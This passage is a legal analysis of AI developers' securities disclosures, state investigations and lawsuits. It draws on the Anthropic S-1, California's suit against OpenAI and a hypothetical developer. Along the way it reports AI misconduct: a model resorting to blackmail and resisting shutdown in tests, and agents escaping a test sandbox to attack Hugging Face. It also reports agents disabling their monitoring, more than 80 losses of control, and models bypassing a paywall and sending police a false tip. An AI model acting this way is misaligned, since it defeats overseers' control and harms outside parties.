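The closest precedent for a misleading safety framework is *SEC v. SolarWinds*. SolarWinds sells network management software. From 2017 its website carried a "Security Statement" for customers, in which it described strong passwords, limits on what employees could access, secure software development and constant network monitoring. In December 2020 the company announced that hackers had hidden malicious code in its Orion product, and as many as 18,000 customers had downloaded the affected updates.

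The SEC sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It quoted a 2018 presentation in which Brown wrote that the state of security left the company "in a very vulnerable state for our critical assets." An engineer also warned in 2018 that the remote access system was "not very secure" and that an intruder could do almost anything before the company noticed.

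On July 18, 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case but let the claims about the website continue.

| What the SEC challenged | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Security Statement | Fraud claims survived against the company and Brown | The SEC had plausibly alleged that the descriptions of passwords and access limits were false |
| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts | Dismissed | They were too general for investors to rely on |
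| Risk factors | Dismissed | They already warned bluntly of serious attacks, and two incidents that the company had not yet understood did not require new wording |
| The December 2020 announcement | Dismissed | The company disclosed the severity of the attack within days, while still investigating |
| Internal accounting controls | Dismissed | The law on these controls concerns financial accounting, not cybersecurity |
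| Procedures for deciding what to disclose | Dismissed | Mistakes in applying a procedure did not show that it was badly designed |

SolarWinds argued that the statement was for customers, but the judge reasoned that investors could read it too, since it was on a public website. A safety framework is also public and contains the same kind of specific, present-tense claims about internal practice. The ruling against Brown also matters, because a head of safety who approves a system card while contradicting it in internal messages could be sued personally.

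The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 and said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. No court decided whether the Security Statement was false, and other judges need not follow Engelmayer's reasoning. But private investors can cite that reasoning in their own lawsuits, and SolarWinds investors had already obtained a $26 million settlement from the company.

### What Anthropic told investors

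Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, shows how a frontier developer describes safety when it faces liability under section 11. The company amended it on November 2 and 10. Trading began on November 19, after an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

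Mills (2026) found in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk factors in Anthropic's filing run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. A long list doesn't protect a company if it omits a material fact, so it helps to compare particular passages with what Anthropic has told the public.

Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that "concerns have been raised," inside the company and elsewhere, that advanced AI without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, criticized the passive wording and thought the filing played down the danger considerably. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, four nonprofits suing five AI developers quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. The two statements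 are compatible, because Amodei was talking about AI in general and Anthropic acknowledged internal concern in the filing. But an investor who read only the filing would not learn how seriously Amodei takes the risk.

**Behavior in testing.** Anthropic told investors that its models had shown attempts to resist shutdown and "behavior resembling blackmail." This avoids the mistake in the Alphabet case because it describes something that has happened. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 was more specific, reporting that the model resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs in one version of a fictional scenario. Investors don't need every test result in a prospectus, but the general phrase has to remain a fair summary of the card.

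In its November 2 amendment, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress in AI research (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The version filed a week earlier did not include this sentence. Once Anthropic meets the threshold, repeating "may" in a quarterly report would present something that has already happened as only a possibility, as Facebook's risk factor did.

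A company that borrows a definition from a frequently revised voluntary policy should tell investors which version it means and check that its legal compliance framework covers the danger being defined. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) lists loss of control among the risks in Anthropic's compliance framework, and AI that speeds up its own development could contribute to that risk.

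According to *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), Anthropic warned in the October filing that it might not notice such an acceleration until afterward and might then be unable to assess or reduce the risks adequately. A system card that expressed complete confidence in the company's tests would contradict this warning, but a framework that describes how the company tests its models does not, since a careful process can fail.

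Anthropic warned that any safety incident "could prove significantly damaging to our business" (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). The nonprofits' complaint cites news reports from before the October filing that Anthropic's models had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip and had bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. A court would read the warning together with the rest of the filing to decide whether investors were told that incidents had occurred. Anthropic could also answer a fraud claim by arguing that the market already knew about these two incidents from the press.

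Anthropic told investors that regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures" to justify scrutinizing it more closely than less open competitors. It also warned that the rules it advocates could raise its own compliance costs. Saying that regulators have already used its disclosures this way is more accurate than presenting the risk as purely hypothetical. It also supports the complaint that disclosure laws can penalize candor, although a company preparing to sell shares has its own reasons to emphasize regulatory burdens.

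At the opening bell on November 19, Amodei said Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe." Mowshowitz, however, had read the October filing to mean that Anthropic would host outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, but would adopt its other proposals for pacing AI development only if the whole industry did. An investor who expected Anthropic to slow down on its own might later feel misled, as might one who expected no slowdown.

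Federal law protects many of a company's predictions and plans if they come with meaningful warnings, but not if they are made in connection with an initial public offering. Anthropic might argue that the offering was over by the time Amodei spoke. The general counsel should still assume that the protection does not apply to a speech on the first day of trading, and should take the speech's sentences from the prospectus.

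Max Tegmark, a safety campaigner, accused Anthropic of warning the public about self-improving AI while boasting to investors that it was a "competitive advantage." According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's filing presents such AI as the core of the business plan. The two claims are consistent, because a technology can be both profitable and dangerous. A company gets into trouble when it tells investors only about the profits and the public only about the dangers, but Anthropic's filing covers both.

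Securities law requires certain disclosures and prohibits half-truths, but Lansing goes too far in saying that companies must legally tell "the whole truth" in a registration statement. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. Chakravorti (2026) makes a stronger criticism in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, arguing that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. He proposes a second prospectus for the public. SB 53's transparency reports already serve a small part of that purpose.

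### What an error could cost

Nothing so far shows that Anthropic's registration statement contained a material error, but the offering was large enough that an error could lead to billions of dollars in claims. Section 11 damages are roughly the price an investor paid, capped at the offering price, minus the shares' value when the investor sues or the price at which the investor sold them. If an error came to light and the shares fell to $60, someone who bought at the $83 offering price could claim $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion across all 980 million shares. Someone who paid $111.50 when trading opened could also claim only $23 a share under section 11, and would have to prove fraud to recover the rest.

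Section 11 damages are normally zero while the shares trade above $83. Anthropic's chief financial officer sold 830,000 shares on November 27 at average prices of about $90 and $92 (Rao, 2026, *SEC Form 4*).

Sales like that also make later section 11 claims harder. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that investors must trace their shares to the registration statement they say was misleading. The officer's shares came from exercised employee stock options, so they probably were not part of the public offering. Once such shares mix with shares from the offering, a person who buys on the exchange may be unable to show which kind they own.

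### Other developers and other lawsuits

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have been listed for years, so investors can already sue them under Rule 10b-5 over a system card. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is also listed, under the symbol SPCX. AI is only part of these companies' business, which makes it harder to show that a safety claim moved the share price. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when Anthropic listed. A company can submit a draft registration statement to the SEC confidentially, so the public may not know that it is preparing to sell shares.

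No court has yet decided whether a frontier developer misled investors about catastrophic risk, so the best guides are cases about driverless cars. General Motors investors were able to pursue their claim over the term "Level 4," but in 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed Tesla investors' claims that Elon Musk had exaggerated the safety and abilities of the company's self-driving software. The nonprofits' suit against five AI developers relies on California's consumer law, so it is not an investor case.

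An investor would have an easier case over a false test result than over a broken promise to be careful, because a test result can be checked and the company's own records would show who knew it was wrong. Proving loss would be harder. If the company overstated its model's refusal rate and its share price did not move on the day it corrected the figure, investors would have nothing to claim.

### Reconciling the two sets of documents

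Researchers and policy staff usually draft a company's safety documents, such as system cards, while finance staff, outside securities lawyers and underwriters' lawyers draft its prospectus. The two groups may never read each other's work closely.

Suppose Alder plans to go public in April 2028, five months after correcting the system card that understated its model's dangerous answers.

| Safety record | Draft prospectus | Change needed |
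|---|---|---|
| The November 2027 correction | "Our safeguards could fail to perform as we describe" | Explain that they did fail, for how long, and what Alder did |
| The framework gives outside experts four weeks with each new model | "Competition may lead us to shorten testing" | Delete the sentence, or amend the framework before any shorter test |
| The card says the model "did not complete the attack in 50 attempts" | "Our model cannot carry out cyberattacks" | Use the sentence from the card |
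| A confidential summary to the state reports that internal agents twice disabled their monitoring | No mention | Decide whether investors would consider it material; the state's confidentiality rules don't settle that |
| The card has no section on attempts to resist shutdown | "Our models have attempted to resist shutdown" | Check whether the card left out a result it should have included |

The safety lead should read the whole prospectus, and a securities lawyer should read the framework, the recent system cards, the incident reports and the summaries sent to the state. They should then search the risk factors for "could," "may," "might" and "if," and ask the owner of the incident log whether each event described as possible has already happened. For each "we believe" statement, someone should record who believes it, what evidence supports it, and which senior people disagree.

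Alder should repeat the check just before the registration statement takes effect, because liability under section 11 depends on whether the statement was accurate at that point. Anthropic amended its filing twice in 15 days, and a frontier developer can finish a dangerous-capability test or suffer an incident in less time. If Alder releases a model during the offering, it should keep the system card in its usual form. SEC rules let a company keep publishing ordinary factual information for customers, but adding praise for the company's prospects to the card could look like an unlawful attempt to sell shares.

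After listing, the company compares its safety disclosures with what it tells investors as part of every quarterly report. The simplest way to do this is through a disclosure committee that includes the safety lead. The committee also needs to see incidents that SB 53 does not require the company to report, such as a theft of model weights that injures nobody. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2023, a listed company ordinarily has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material.

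Where a safety disclosure conflicts with what investors were told, Alder's staff should check both against the test record and correct whichever is wrong. If they only make the two match, they could repeat the same false statement in both.

### What directors' insurance covers

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays legal costs, settlements and judgments when investors sue executives. For a listed company, it usually also covers securities claims against the company itself. It rarely covers fines, so Alder would probably have to pay any SB 53 penalty itself.

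Anthropic told investors that its directors and officers (D&O) insurance costs were rising (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). It also disclosed a Federal Trade Commission demand for information, uncapped promises to cover some customers' or partners' losses, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. It warned that insurers might lack the expertise, as well as the money, to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Insurers read these filings too, and the head of cyber insurance at Liberty called the warning "a signal" (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*).

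Even an ordinary lawsuit can cost more than a policy covers. Suppose Alder has $50 million of cover and must pay the first $5 million itself. It settles an investors' suit for $70 million after spending $8 million on lawyers, and the policy counts legal costs toward its limit. Of the $78 million total, the insurers pay $50 million and Alder pays $28 million. Some policies reserve a separate amount for individual directors, so the company's own claims cannot use up all the money.

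The exclusions in a directors and officers (D&O) insurance policy matter more than its coverage limit. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for D&O and some other policies. It removes cover for claims arising from the use, development or deployment of AI, including claims over what a company said about its AI. A bank might accept that, but for an AI developer it would exclude almost any lawsuit investors are likely to bring, so the general counsel should have it deleted or narrowed before signing.

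Policies also exclude deliberate fraud, though the exclusion usually applies only after a final court decision, and California law bars insurers from paying for a policyholder's willful wrongdoing. A good policy keeps one executive's knowledge from affecting the others' cover. Without that term, the whole board could lose its cover because the head of product knew Alder's system card was false.

The insurance application should also match the safety record. Insurers commonly ask whether anyone knows of facts that could lead to a claim. If Alder had answered no on October 28, 2027, ten days after publishing the card, the answer would have been false, because the head of product had known about the error since October 20. The insurer might then refuse to pay or try to cancel the policy. D&O policies generally cover claims made during the policy period, so Alder should also have considered notifying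 its insurer when it received the anonymous memo on November 8. Timely notice can bring a later lawsuit under the existing policy, even if the insurer adds an AI exclusion at renewal.

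## Responding to a state investigation or lawsuit

A company that learns of a state investigation may have to tell its lawyers, insurers and investors. Most investigations start with a news report, a complaint from a customer or employee, or a letter from an attorney general, often months before anyone sues. What the company writes during those months can affect whether the state sues and what it can prove.

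### How an investigation begins

OpenAI heard from states in several ways during 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| June 1 | Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT |
| June 12 | New York serves a subpoena on behalf of 42 states |
| August 4 | A group of attorneys general writes to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack |
| August 24 | Alabama, a member of that group, announces its own subpoena |
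| September | California opens a formal investigation and, at the end of the month, serves a subpoena |
| October 14 | Eight more states sue |
| November 16 | California sues |

*42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) describes the June subpoena of OpenAI as the broadest state investigation of an AI company up to that time. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports that the investigation concerned possible harm to users and that the subpoena arrived days after OpenAI filed to go public. A company in that position has to consider whether to mention the investigation in its draft prospectus.

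A company is not legally required to answer a letter from an attorney general, but ignoring one is risky. In the August letter, released by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), the states had already concluded that OpenAI "failed to confirm" that its test environment was isolated. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena 20 days after that letter. A company should reply with facts it has checked and say when it expects to know more, since a false reassurance can be a new violation.

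### What an attorney general can demand

California's attorney general can issue an investigative subpoena before filing a lawsuit, without a judge's approval or evidence that the company broke the law. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that an agency can investigate merely because it suspects the law is being violated, "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not."

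A company that objects to a subpoena can negotiate, or it can refuse to comply and make the state ask a court to enforce it. The judge considers whether the state has authority to investigate the subject, whether the demand is specific enough, and whether the documents are reasonably relevant. Judges enforce most subpoenas, although they may narrow them. A company that disobeys the judge's order is in contempt of court.

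The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) shows how much a state can ask for. Alabama addressed it to OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, and made 16 requests under its deceptive trade practices law. Some of the demands are hard to meet:

| What Alabama demanded | The difficulty |
|---|---|
| Every document relating to the July attack or the tests behind it | This includes logs from hundreds of agents |
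| The name of every employee who raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing | Some may have complained in confidence |
| Every earlier version of each document | Drafts of public statements show what the company took out |
| For each destroyed document, who destroyed it, when and why | This probably covers the agents' messages that OpenAI deleted on July 4 |
| A list of privileged documents with authors, recipients and subjects | The list shows when the company first consulted lawyers |
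| An affidavit from whoever compiled the response | One person swears to searches that many people carried out |

The state's demand for names conflicts with the anonymity that a large frontier developer must offer some of its staff. The developer can truthfully say it does not know who used its anonymous channel, hand over the reports, and ask the state to keep any other names confidential.

Alabama also allowed OpenAI to redact privileged passages but not trade secrets. SB 53 lets a company redact trade secrets from a published system card, but that rule does not apply to a subpoena. To protect a training method or a working attack, the company has to negotiate an agreement about who may see the document.

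### The dispute over what OpenAI handed over

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, receives a request for every document about its faulty biology filter, and a search finds 2 million. A lawyer can review perhaps 50 documents an hour, so the whole set would take 40,000 hours. Twenty lawyers working 40 hours a week would need 50 weeks. If the state agrees to start with documents from 12 employees in the six weeks around the error, the search might find 60,000, which the same team could review in a week and a half.

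Alder should propose this within days of receiving the subpoena and send the most useful records first, such as a timeline, the test results and a list of similar incidents. Instead of sending copies of logs that contain attack methods, it can let investigators read them on a secure computer. If the talks fail, its letters will show a judge that it tried to reach an agreement.

In its lawsuit, the California Attorney General's office alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering" of public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it engaged constructively with the office and shared information. No judge has decided which account is right.

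OpenAI may have had good reasons for holding some material back. A description of how its agents escaped could help attackers, and some records probably contain the secrets of companies whose systems the agents entered. California also sued within seven weeks of the September subpoena, which left little time to produce everything. But OpenAI had already told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. Since it had counted those incidents, it cannot easily blame a lack of time for failing to describe them.

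In 2019, more than a year into its investigation of Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica affair, California asked a judge to enforce its subpoenas. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed a full lawsuit against OpenAI much sooner. Once a suit is under way, the state can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, so OpenAI may have gained little by withholding material.

### What California alleges

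The state filed *People v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, the for-profit OpenAI Group PBC, and up to 100 unnamed parties. California practice allows the state to name those parties later, so executives could still become defendants. The complaint's caption cites the UCL and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms or interferes with a whole community.

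The deception claim compares OpenAI's assurances with its conduct.

| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It monitored its models robustly | It ignored or missed signs of trouble for weeks, then learned of the attack from Hugging Face |
| It tested them in secure sandboxes | The test environment was flawed, and agents got out |
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately removed or omitted safeguards during experiments |

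The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and continued tests despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. Even if customers never saw those policies, they are evidence of what OpenAI considered adequate.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports a further allegation based on OpenAI's own publications. In early October, the company disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If that is right, the weakness continued after the July attack, or OpenAI was at least still discovering its extent.

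The figure of more than 80 losses of control is strong evidence because it came from OpenAI, but its meaning is less clear. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by September 30 OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organizations about misaligned activity by its models. The number of organizations notified doesn't establish the number of events, since one event can affect several organizations or none. SB 53 treats a loss of control as reportable only if it kills or injures someone, so many of the 80 events may never have been reportable. A company that gives a state such a number should attach the definition it used, because the number will probably appear in a press conference without one. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents," as quoted by Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For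 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The argument that other labs share the problem does little against the deception claim, which depends on whether OpenAI's own assurances were true. It is more useful against the nuisance claim, where a court considers whether the company's conduct was reasonable. The stronger safeguards could persuade a judge that a broad order is unnecessary, but they do not make the earlier assurances accurate.

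### Why the state relied on general laws

SB 53 would have been difficult to use in this case because it took effect only in January 2026 and a state official had already said that the attack fell below its reporting threshold. Government lawyers can generally use the UCL against conduct from the previous four years, including assurances that OpenAI gave in 2023 or 2024. The UCL also covers any misleading claim about security or testing, whether or not it concerns a catastrophic risk, and has no exception for honest mistakes.

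The remedies differ too. SB 53's enforcement section provides for fines, while under the UCL a judge can order a company to change its practices.

SB 53 could still matter despite the caption. If OpenAI broke its published safety framework in July, the state could cite that breach as an unlawful practice under the UCL.

The nuisance claim is bolder. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for home interiors despite knowing it was dangerous. The companies eventually paid $305 million toward removing the paint. California can argue that OpenAI likewise knew of a danger and exposed the public to it, since its agents can reach almost anything connected to the internet.

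But lead paint was already on the walls of people's homes, while much of the harm from OpenAI's testing is a risk of future attacks. Courts elsewhere have resisted extending nuisance law to business practices. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. OpenAI can also argue that it has fixed its test environment, which would leave no nuisance to remove. The October disclosure about disabled monitoring is the state's best answer.

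### What the state wants and what happens next

Boone reported that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. The caption also lists civil penalties. These go to the government, unlike the monetary damages Barmann says the state is seeking, which compensate a victim. Hugging Face would have to bring its own suit to recover its losses. The profits OpenAI would give up may be hard to calculate because one of the two models in the attack was never for sale.

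The state can ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order issued before trial that lasts while the case continues. In 2020, before any trial, a San Francisco judge ordered Uber and Lyft to stop classifying their drivers as contractors. An appeals court agreed, but voters changed the law before the order took effect. A similar order might require OpenAI to get outside approval of its test environment before running another hacking test.

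A defendant in California ordinarily has 30 days to respond after receiving a lawsuit, so OpenAI's first formal reply was not due before mid-December. It can answer the allegations one by one or argue that they would not violate the law even if true. A judge will decide the UCL claim, because the California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that there is no right to a jury in such cases. A week after the filing, Bonta was still claiming in his newsletter that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety," according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

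### How the other lawsuits differ

| | Florida | Eight states | Four nonprofits | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filed in 2026 | June | October | November | November |
| Defendants | Five OpenAI entities and Altman | OpenAI | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies | Two OpenAI entities |
| Main subject | ChatGPT's effects on users | ChatGPT's effects on users, especially children | Development of frontier AI | Testing of unreleased models |
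| Legal basis | Consumer law, negligence, product liability, fraud, nuisance | Mainly consumer law; privacy law in some states | UCL | UCL and nuisance |
| What they want | Penalties, damages, profits, court orders | Varies by state | A court order | Penalties, profits, court orders |

Florida's case began seven weeks before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack. It concerns a product people were already using. PPC Land (2026) counts ten claims, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General objects to advertisements that presented ChatGPT as reliable for farming, health care and other tasks without disclosing that it makes mistakes. Some of this looks like ordinary exaggeration, such as Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket." Florida also cites a study in which AI chatbots misreported the news about 45 percent of the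 time, but the study covered several companies' products. The specific assurances to parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers are probably better evidence.

Florida's claim against Altman personally rests on the allegation that he chose which features to release. When a state sues both a company and its chief executive, they may need separate lawyers because their best defenses could conflict. The company might argue that the executive acted without its approval, while the executive might argue that the company's experts had approved everything.

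The eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that nine state courts, including Florida's, will therefore consider many of the same claims in parallel. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety. For example, they say it broke a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Iowa added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

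OpenAI needs one set of checked facts for all these cases, since any lawyer can compare what it tells a court in Iowa with what it tells one in Florida. It also has to plan for conflicting rulings, because one judge might order a warning that another considers unnecessary.

The nonprofits' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, but the nonprofits cannot seek UCL penalties as a state can, and they must show that they lost money or property. Their suit is also far broader than Bonta's. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits argue that five developers have no realistic plan to prevent harm and "must be stopped."

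That breadth may be the suit's biggest weakness. California judges can decline to use the UCL when an order would require them to settle complex questions of economic policy, such as how a whole industry should develop AI. A court could much more easily write and supervise an order about how one company isolates its tests. Still, if a judge lets the case proceed, the nonprofits could obtain internal documents, which would matter to all five companies even if the nonprofits eventually lost.

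### Counting violations

The UCL's maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, far below SB 53's $1 million, but the total can still be large because California courts have been willing to count many violations in a single case.

In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), California proved that the company's marketing had hidden or understated serious complications of its pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge counted 153,351 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law, based largely on how many times the company had circulated misleading messages. He imposed $1,250 for each violation, half the maximum, for a total of about $344 million. An appeals court removed about $42 million because the state had not proved what sales staff said in conversations with doctors. It upheld the remaining $302 million and rejected the argument that the penalty was unconstitutionally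 large.

The same approach applies to Alder's false system card of October 18, 2027. The card understated the number of dangerous answers, and Alder repeated the figure on October 25. The model exceeded the limit in Alder's safety framework until November 10. Suppose that sales staff emailed the card to 12,000 customers in California during those 23 days, that Alder's worldwide turnover in the year before any European fine was €600 million, and that none of its defenses succeed.

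| Law | Maximum | Count | Most Alder could owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Two false statements and one breach of the framework | $3 million |
| UCL | $2,500 per violation | 12,000 emails | $30 million |
| False Advertising Law | $2,500 per violation | The same 12,000 emails | Another $30 million |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same three as SB 53 | $7 million |
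| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not needed | €18 million |

At the rate in *Johnson & Johnson*, penalties under the two California consumer laws would total $30 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. The SB 53 penalty would be the larger one if Alder only posted the card on its website and nobody can show who read it. The state would then need another way to count violations, such as visits to the page.

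The state might try to count each email as a separate statement under SB 53 too. That would raise the maximum penalty to more than $12 billion, over 20 times Alder's revenue of $520 million. A court would almost certainly refuse, since the act ties each penalty to the severity of the violation and the Constitution forbids excessive fines. Under the RAISE Act, Alder could argue that a "subsequent" violation means one that follows an earlier judgment, which would reduce its maximum penalty from $7 million to $3 million.

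The European figure is based on the assumption that the missing filter breached Alder's duty to reduce systemic risks. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information in answer to a formal request, so a careless reply can lead to a fine as large as the one for the original failure.

Correcting the error quickly would have saved Alder most of the UCL penalty. The head of product learned of the error on October 20. If the emails went out at a steady rate, stopping them that day would have limited the total to about 1,000 emails and the maximum UCL penalty to roughly $2.6 million.

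### Who enforces the law in New York

New York divides the work between two offices. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on November 17, 2026. It will pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, and help other investigators in the attorney general's office. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead the unit, and that it was still hiring.

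DIGIT, the AI office in the Department of Financial Services, receives incident reports and handles registration through a portal it opened on November 10. It can impose some penalties itself for failures involving disclosure statements or the fees that fund state oversight, but only the attorney general can sue over a false safety claim or a missing incident report. A company reporting an incident to DIGIT should therefore write the report as if ASSET's lawyers will read it.

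A new unit with few staff will probably begin with cases that are easy to prove. It is easier to show that a developer never registered or missed the 72-hour deadline than to show that its system card described a test too favorably.

### Negotiating a settlement

Most state consumer cases end in a settlement. The company usually pays money, accepts a court order about its future conduct, and admits nothing. In 2023, for example, Google agreed to pay California $93 million and give users clearer information about location tracking, after the state's attorney general accused it of deceiving them.

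The conduct terms of a settlement deserve more attention than the payment. They could require an AI developer to accept an outside monitor, allow independent checks of its test environments, or report to the state incidents that SB 53 does not cover. A state can use these terms to secure duties that its legislature considered and dropped. A company may reasonably object that the settlement binds it but not its competitors.

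As with a safety framework, Alder should promise steps it controls rather than results. For example, it could promise to have an outside engineer inspect its sandbox before each hacking test. It should also ask for an end date, a way to change the terms as its models change, and a short period to fix minor lapses. Each violation of a UCL injunction can bring a penalty of up to $6,000, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A judge can also hold the company in contempt.

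Public promises made to calm a dispute carry the same risk as an agreement signed by the state. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and other developers accepted a White House framework that called for more internal oversight and independent audits, according to Duball. The framework is not binding, but a company that advertises its participation and skips the audits has made a misleading statement.

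### Whether to cooperate or resist

OpenAI's history with Bonta suggests that cooperation can help a company but does not protect it from a later lawsuit. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that in September 2025 Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Altman about children's safety and thought the company was acting urgently. That goodwill helped OpenAI complete a valuable transaction the next month, when his office let it restructure as a for-profit company in return for commitments on safety and on its charitable mission. By May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organizations was urging him to reopen the deal (EyesOnOpenAI, 2026), and in November he sued OpenAI after new facts emerged on another subject.

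A company that cooperates also gives the state evidence to use against it. OpenAI's disclosure that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times became the most quoted allegation against it. Withholding the number would have been worse, since a company that answers a subpoena falsely can face obstruction charges. But OpenAI could have provided the number with a table showing what each agent did, whether anyone was harmed, and what the company changed afterward.

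A company should be more careful with privileged documents than with other records. In *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004), a California appeals court held that a company that had given its lawyers' investigation report to federal authorities could no longer keep it from investors who were suing. If an AI developer gives the California attorney general its lawyers' interview notes to show good faith, other states and private plaintiffs can probably get them too. The developer can give the state the underlying facts instead.

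A company resisting a state investigation or lawsuit does best when it contests questions of law. X Corp. persuaded an appeals court that California could not make it report how it handled hate speech. xAI asked a federal judge to block California's training data law before the state had enforced it, but the judge initially refused. Neither company had to hide documents to make its argument. Refusing to describe known incidents, by contrast, gives the state a reason to sue and lets a judge suspect that the withheld facts are damaging.

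A company's treatment of its staff during an investigation also matters. Duball cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One had been OpenAI's contact with METR and Redwood Research during their review of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Even if that is true, investigators will want to speak to them, and other employees may conclude that talking to outsiders is dangerous. A general counsel should review any such dismissal beforehand and preserve the employee's records.

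### Whether the fines are large enough to deter

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. By that reasoning, if Alder would earn $40 million by skipping a required test and launching early, and had a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $400 million to make the test worthwhile. The expected cost of a $1 million penalty under SB 53 is $100,000, and even the $60 million maximum under the two consumer laws has an expected cost of only $6 million.

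Larger penalties have not always worried investors either. Google's $93 million payment equaled about three hours of its parent company's revenue. Facebook's share price rose in July 2019 when news broke that the Federal Trade Commission would fine it $5 billion, about 9 percent of its previous year's revenue, for violating an earlier privacy order.

Defenders of modest fines can answer that the calculation leaves out most of what a violation costs. If Alder were found to have broken its own safety rules, it could lose hospital and bank customers and face investor lawsuits, and directors who knew could be held liable. An injunction that delayed its next model by three months might cost more than all the fines combined. Very large fines could also lead companies to write less detailed frameworks and fight every subpoena, so the state would learn less.

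That defense is stronger for a company like Alder than for the largest developers, which can absorb lawsuits and whose customers have few alternatives. It also depends on courts being willing to issue injunctions, and no court has yet issued one against a frontier developer over catastrophic risk. Europe accounts for company size more directly by tying the maximum fine to turnover, since 3 percent hurts a company with €30 billion in turnover about as much as one with €600 million.

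States can also raise the chance of detection. If audits and employee reports increased it from 10 to 50 percent, the fine needed to outweigh Alder's $40 million gain would fall from $400 million to $80 million. That is still 80 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation, but it is within the range that California courts have upheld under the consumer laws.
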